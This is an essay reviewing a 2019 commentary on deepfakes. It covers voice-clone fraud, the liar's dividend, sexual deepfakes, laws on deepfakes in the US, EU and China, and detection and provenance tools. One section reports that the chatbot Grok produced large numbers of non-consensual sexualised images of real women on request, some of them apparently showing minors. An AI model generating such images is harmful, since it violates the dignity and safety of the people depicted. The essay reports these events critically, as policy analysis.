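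In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes. This was a small test of Bateman's view on market stability, but the result is what he would have expected.

Criminals have done more damage with private fakes. In 2019 they apparently cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded his British subordinate to transfer $243,000. The subordinate recognised his boss's slight accent and the melody of his voice. Bateman says one company claimed to need only five minutes of recorded speech to make a convincing clone, and that a caller could control the cloned voice by typing. He also suggests that criminals might use deepfakes in live video calls, where poor picture quality would hide the flaws.

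Something like this happened in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup joined a video meeting with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and then transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million), roughly a hundred times the sum stolen in 2019.

It is hard to tell how common such frauds are. Bateman cites official US figures for 2019, when businesses reported more than $1.7 billion in losses from fraudulent payment requests and individuals reported $667 million in losses to people posing as relatives, officials or well-known companies. For 2024, the FBI put the business losses at about $2.8 billion, and the Federal Trade Commission put the individual losses at about $2.95 billion. Neither total separates deepfakes from ordinary emails and phone calls, so the increases are weak evidence of AI's effect. Bateman expected most criminals to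 keep using simpler methods because a skilled liar can deceive people by phone without a cloned voice, but the totals can't be used to test that prediction.

### The liar's dividend

Stanton also warned that people caught misbehaving on video could dismiss the video as a deepfake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this kind of denial in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians from a written report or a video, then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician.

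In some versions, the politician falsely called the story misinformation, and either stressed how hard it had become to know what was true or blamed political opponents to rally supporters. In others, the politician apologised or did not respond. When the scandal was in writing, both kinds of denial increased support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent. They had little effect when the scandal was on video. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

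This is good evidence that the liar's dividend exists, but not in the form Stanton described, since her example was a video. The finding on video may not last, though, because the researchers ran their experiments before realistic AI video became common. Participants in 2026 might find the same denial more believable. Walker reports that experts feared voters in the midterms would start to doubt real recordings. That is a reason to repeat the experiments, but it can't replace new results.

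Politicians have tried to dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd meeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit was an AI fake. The photograph was real, and the claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and other cameras had recorded the crowd. The same claim about a genuine recording of a private conversation would be much harder to disprove.

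Successful denials are also hard to count outside an experiment. In 2019 Farid told Mother Jones that about half a dozen politicians from developing countries, whom he did not name, had asked him to analyse videos that appeared to show them in compromising sexual situations. A politician who asks for this may be the victim of a forgery or may hope to discredit a real video, and the public often cannot tell which.

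Chesney and Citron's theory concerns a guilty person who benefits when people doubt a real recording. But in Gabon, Bongo's government released a recording that was probably real and needed people to believe it, so the public's doubts hurt him. Distrust of video can therefore harm honest speakers as well as help liars.

### The harm she left out

The most common use of deepfakes in 2019 was pornography, which Stanton did not mention. Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online that year and found that 96 per cent were pornographic. Bateman cites the percentage and presumes that the people shown in the videos had not consented. The count did not include private fakes such as cloned voices on the telephone, so pornography's true share of all deepfakes was probably lower, but sexual videos still far outnumbered the political ones that worried governments.

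People first made these videos of celebrities, because the software needed a lot of footage of each face. By 2020 a single photograph was enough, according to Bateman, so anyone with a public social media profile could become a target. He thought criminals could use such fakes for blackmail, but that a major shift to them was unlikely because existing extortion methods were profitable and needed little skill. Local authorities in India said in April 2020 that they had already received reports of blackmail with deepfakes.

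Grok, the chatbot built into X, later made such images much easier to produce. In May 2025 users began asking it to replace the clothes of women in photographs with bikinis or lingerie. A user only had to reply to someone's picture with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered image publicly. By late December this had become a trend. Reuters found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January 2026. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined.

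AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, analysed 20,000 images that Grok made over the Christmas week and judged that 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger. Grok's separate website and app produced more explicit material. AI Forensics found that almost 10 per cent of 800 items recovered from them showed realistic, very young people in sexual activity. By March, Irish police had 244 open investigations connected with Grok, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material.

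On 9 January, X limited image replies from Grok's account to paying subscribers, but other users could still alter pictures with X's editing feature or on Grok's own website. Five days later, Musk's AI company announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. Some users still could, and people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June 2026.

Stanton's omission is defensible. She was asked about damage to "global markets or international affairs", and a fake sex video of a private person would not usually affect either. She also wrote that deepfakes could humiliate and blackmail people, which covers much of what sexual deepfakes do to their victims.

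The defence is only partly convincing. Carnegie names no interviewer, so Stanton may have written the questions herself. Her answer also mentions humiliation and blackmail, which fall outside the question as worded, so she was willing to go beyond it. The question of how urgent the problem was had no such limit, yet she considered only violence and elections in answering it. Judged by those alone, the danger still lay in the future, although thousands of women were already victims.

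The Grok episode also became an international dispute, though it began with fake pictures of women in bikinis and not with the political deepfakes that Stanton had expected to unsettle relations between countries. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked the chatbot in January 2026. When the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, raised the possibility of banning X, Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the US Congress, called for sanctions against Britain if it did.

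## What became of her three proposals

Stanton's first proposal was that countries should define inappropriate uses of deepfakes. The US Congress has now done so for intimate images, but not for political fakes. American lawmakers have found it easiest to agree about sexual deepfakes, which Stanton left out.

### Definitions in American law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery, whether real or made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or more if the victim is a minor. The Act also puts a duty on platforms, which none of Stanton's proposals did. If someone asks a platform to take down an intimate image of themselves, the platform has 48 hours to remove it and any identical copies it knows about.

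The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the Act, says platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way to receive these requests. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta and X, to remind them of their obligations. The FTC also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It said they appeared to have no removal process and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not ban the tools themselves, so the warnings target these businesses indirectly.

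Prosecutors have also used the Act's criminal provisions. James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Act, and in September 2026 he received 15 years in prison. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that his crimes involved real images as well as AI-generated ones, and threats of violence against numerous victims. His sentence is therefore a poor guide to what someone would get for only publishing a deepfake. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women.

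The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other free-speech groups support the Act's aim but object to its removal system. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives users no formal way to contest a takedown. A platform has 48 hours to decide and risks a large penalty, so it may simply delete whatever people complain about. Enforcement began only about six months ago, so it is too early to say how often this happens.

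By August 2026, 48 states had their own laws on sexual deepfakes. Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology, and xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, sued to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) argues that xAI is right. He thinks people should shun nudify apps and those who use them, but he calls the law badly drafted and far too broad. His complaint is mainly about the drafting, so a narrower ban might survive a legal challenge.

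Laws on political deepfakes have done badly in court. In 2024 California passed two laws on deceptive election deepfakes. The first required large platforms to remove or label them, and the second restricted their distribution. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first because it conflicted with Section 230 and the second because it violated the First Amendment. Kadri had described both obstacles in his Carnegie paper.

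A broader federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that it would give everyone a property right in their voice and likeness, and prohibit people from distributing unauthorised deepfakes or offering tools designed mainly to make them. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove such fakes could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, and lets users contest removals. TikTok and YouTube support it. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects that the penalties would encourage platforms to remove lawful posts. Senators from both parties also raised concerns about free speech.

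The sexual deepfake laws and the NO FAKES bill are easier to write because both depend on consent. The person shown knows whether they agreed and can say so when asking for a removal. Rules on election deepfakes usually depend on whether a video deceives voters, and officials who decide that are close to deciding which campaign claims are true. The NO FAKES bill would not avoid this problem entirely. Trump never agreed to appear in the sp.a video, for example, so under such a law the party would have had to show that the video was parody.

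### Labels in Europe and China

The EU has concentrated on disclosure. Its AI Act of 2024 defines deepfakes more broadly than Stanton did, covering realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though a discreet disclosure is enough for obvious satire or art. Companies that supply AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving suppliers of generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

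A person who makes a fake to deceive people has no reason to disclose it, so the duty to disclose mostly affects honest publishers. The automatic marks are more promising because the supplier adds them regardless of what the user intends. But a forger can remove some marks or use software that never adds them.

Stanton's remark that she had seen no sign of official concern in China was out of date within a year. In November 2019 Chinese regulators announced that, from January 2020, people who published deepfakes would have to label them and could not use them to spread false news. Rules that took effect in 2023 required consent from anyone whose face or voice a user wanted to edit. Since September 2025 China has required visible labels on AI-generated media that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels.

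China has gone further than either the EU or the United States in defining misuse. But its definition would be a bad one to copy, because a government that censors the news can call any unwelcome recording false.

### The law she wanted to copy

Stanton's second proposal was a deepfakes version of the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects a company that shares information with other companies or the government only if the information is a "cyber threat indicator", such as the address of a server that sends out malicious software, or a "defensive measure", such as a filter that blocks that software. The company must also meet other conditions, including removing certain personal data, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025).

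A company that follows these rules is exempt from antitrust law as well as protected from lawsuits, so competitors can exchange warnings without risking an accusation of collusion. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that sharing is voluntary and that a company has no duty to act on a warning it receives. But federal agencies must share what they know with companies, according to Lawfare.

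The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is still in force, but only through short-term renewals. It expired in September 2025, after ten years, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with some gaps. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes an extension to 30 September 2026. Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) gives the current deadline as 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not.

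The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he will accept one only with an amendment that stops the government from pressing platforms to restrict speech. His objection has little to do with malicious software, but it would apply directly to a deepfakes act in which federal agencies warned platforms about political videos. Stanton's version might have avoided some of this opposition, because she wanted platforms to share information with each other, news agencies and "nongovernmental watchdogs", and did not mention security agencies.

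The Act's troubles also hint at how much difference legal protection makes. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. A deepfakes act might likewise do more to bring in cautious newcomers than to change what happens at the largest platforms, which can already talk to each other.

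### One fake under her law

Suppose that two days before a US Senate election, someone posts a fake recording of a candidate accepting a bribe. Staff at the first platform would have to notice it or act on a user's report, then decide that it met the law's definition of a malicious deepfake. This could easily be the slowest step, as Meta's failure to review the fake Haifa video suggests.

The platform would then write a warning. The most useful part would be a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Other platforms could compare it with the hashes of new uploads without anyone listening to each one. The warning might also include the recording itself, the accounts that first posted it and the reasons for thinking it fake. If the law followed the 2015 Act, staff would have to leave out personal data unrelated to the threat, such as the names of ordinary users who had shared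 the recording. They could include the candidate's voice, which is also personal data, because it is part of the threat.

A second platform could receive the warning within minutes, but it could ignore the warning or decide under its own rules whether to remove the recording, label it or leave it alone. Some fingerprints match only exact copies, and a forger could defeat even those that still match after small changes by editing the recording heavily enough.

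News agencies would receive the warning at the same time. The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker here, because a company uses a threat indicator to protect its own network, while an editor would use the warning to decide what to tell the public. A careful agency would call the candidate, look for independent evidence and either ignore the recording or report that it was fake. The law would probably help most by warning news agencies, since voters could then hear the correction along with the claim.

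A mistake would also do the most damage here. If the recording were real, a wrong or dishonest warning could keep evidence of bribery out of the news until after the vote, and the protection from lawsuits would make it hard to hold the platform responsible. So the law would need at least to require good faith, as the 2015 Act does, and to provide a quick way to withdraw a warning.

### What exists instead

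None of the three powers appears to have passed a law like this. For elections, the nearest substitute is the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, which lets fact-checkers and civil society groups send urgent warnings to platforms around a vote. These warnings do not go from one platform to another.

Platforms share digital fingerprints, called hashes, of intimate images. An adult can use StopNCII.org to create a hash on their own phone or computer, so the picture never leaves the device. The service passes the hash to participating companies, which look for matches. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* asks platforms to consider contributing hashes of images they have already removed, so that others can block them. It directs them to StopNCII.org for images of adults and to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for images of minors.

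This is close to what Stanton proposed, though it is voluntary and covers only intimate images. It causes little dispute because sharing an intimate image without consent is almost never acceptable. A matching system for political deepfakes would also catch news reports and fact-checks that show the same clip.

### Detection since 2019

Stanton's third proposal, more money for detection, was the one governments were already following. DARPA was then running its Media Forensics programme, whose researchers looked for signs of tampering in a file's digital noise, for physical errors such as inconsistent shadows, and for conflicts with other information about the event shown. A successor, Semantic Forensics, began soon afterwards and ran until 2024. Its researchers looked for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings, and tried to work out who had made a fake and whether they meant harm.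 In 2024 DARPA published a catalogue of the resulting tools and set up a public challenge to encourage further work.

The cues Stanton recommended have not lasted well. Deepfakes that blinked appeared soon after Li and colleagues published their test.

Pulse seemed harder to fake. Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, and software can measure the resulting colour change on video. In 2022 Intel announced a detector based on this effect and gave its accuracy as 96 per cent. When the BBC tried the detector the following year, it caught most of the fakes but also labelled several real videos as fake.

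Seibold and colleagues in Berlin reported a more basic problem in 2025. They found a realistic heartbeat in high-quality deepfakes, because the face swap had carried over the colour changes from the person in the original video. A detector that only checks for a pulse would therefore miss these fakes. The researchers suggested examining how blood flow varies across the face, which current fakes may not reproduce correctly. That could work for a while, but it gives forgers another error to fix, as the blinking test did.

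Breathing has been a more reliable sign of fakes, at least in audio. Layton and colleagues at the University of Florida trained software to find breaths in recorded speech, and it separated genuine news recordings from synthetic ones almost perfectly in their test. The synthetic recordings they used rarely contained natural-sounding breaths. Newer voice generators can add breaths, so this result may not hold for them.

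Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark that Chandra and colleagues released in 2025, is a better guide to how detectors perform in practice. It contains about 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated online in 2024, drawn from 88 websites and 52 languages. Chandra's team tested leading open-source detectors on it and scored them by AUC, which measures how reliably a detector ranks fakes above genuine material. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Scores were lower than on older benchmarks by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, drops that would leave a near-perfect detector doing little or no better than guessing.

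Commercial detectors and open-source ones that the researchers retrained on some of the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic experts. Detection has continued to improve without catching up, which is roughly what Stanton meant by an arms race. These fakes date from 2024, and the generators have become much better since.

### Provenance and institutions

Because detectors are unreliable, companies have also tried recording where genuine media comes from. Stanton praised the EU strategy's aim of letting people know how information was produced, but she did not propose a technical system for this. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes a standard for these records. A camera or editing program that follows the standard adds a digitally signed list of its actions to the file. If someone alters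 the picture or the list without adding a new signed entry, the signature no longer matches and software can report the change.

A provenance record could help an honest speaker prove that a recording is genuine more directly than a deepfake detector could. But most genuine recordings still have no such record, so a missing one doesn't show that a recording is fake. Platforms also often discard the records. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real.

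Even a complete record depends on trust in whoever signed it. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, a certificate of authenticity is worthless if people distrust the certifier or do not understand the technology. In Gabon, for example, if Bongo's office had signed his New Year's video, the soldiers who suspected the government of hiding his condition would have had little reason to believe the signature.

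Carnegie later published an argument for relying less on technology. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to distinguish from real recordings, but looks to institutions rather than digital tools for a "backstop". The philosopher Regina Rini had used the word in 2020 for the way recordings keep people honest, since a witness who might be on tape has a reason to tell the truth. Something else has to serve this purpose if recordings no longer can do so reliably. Wilde also discussed the long history of fakery and earlier changes in audiovisual technology with Lawfare's Justin Sherman in *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025).

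Courts offer some support for this approach. They have long dealt with forged documents, doctored photographs and lying witnesses, and each side can question where a recording came from and who made it. A former litigator writes in Tech Policy Press that attempts to use the liar's dividend in court have failed. That is encouraging, but a newspaper editor may have only an hour to assess a recording, rather than the months a court can take, and can't compel people to testify as a court can.

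Institutions also have to be strong enough for the task. The essay on certificates in Tech Policy Press warns that universities, libraries and journalism are under financial and political strain, and that platforms have cut their trust and safety teams. Rebuilding these institutions would be slower and more expensive than buying a detector, and legislation can't make the public trust them.
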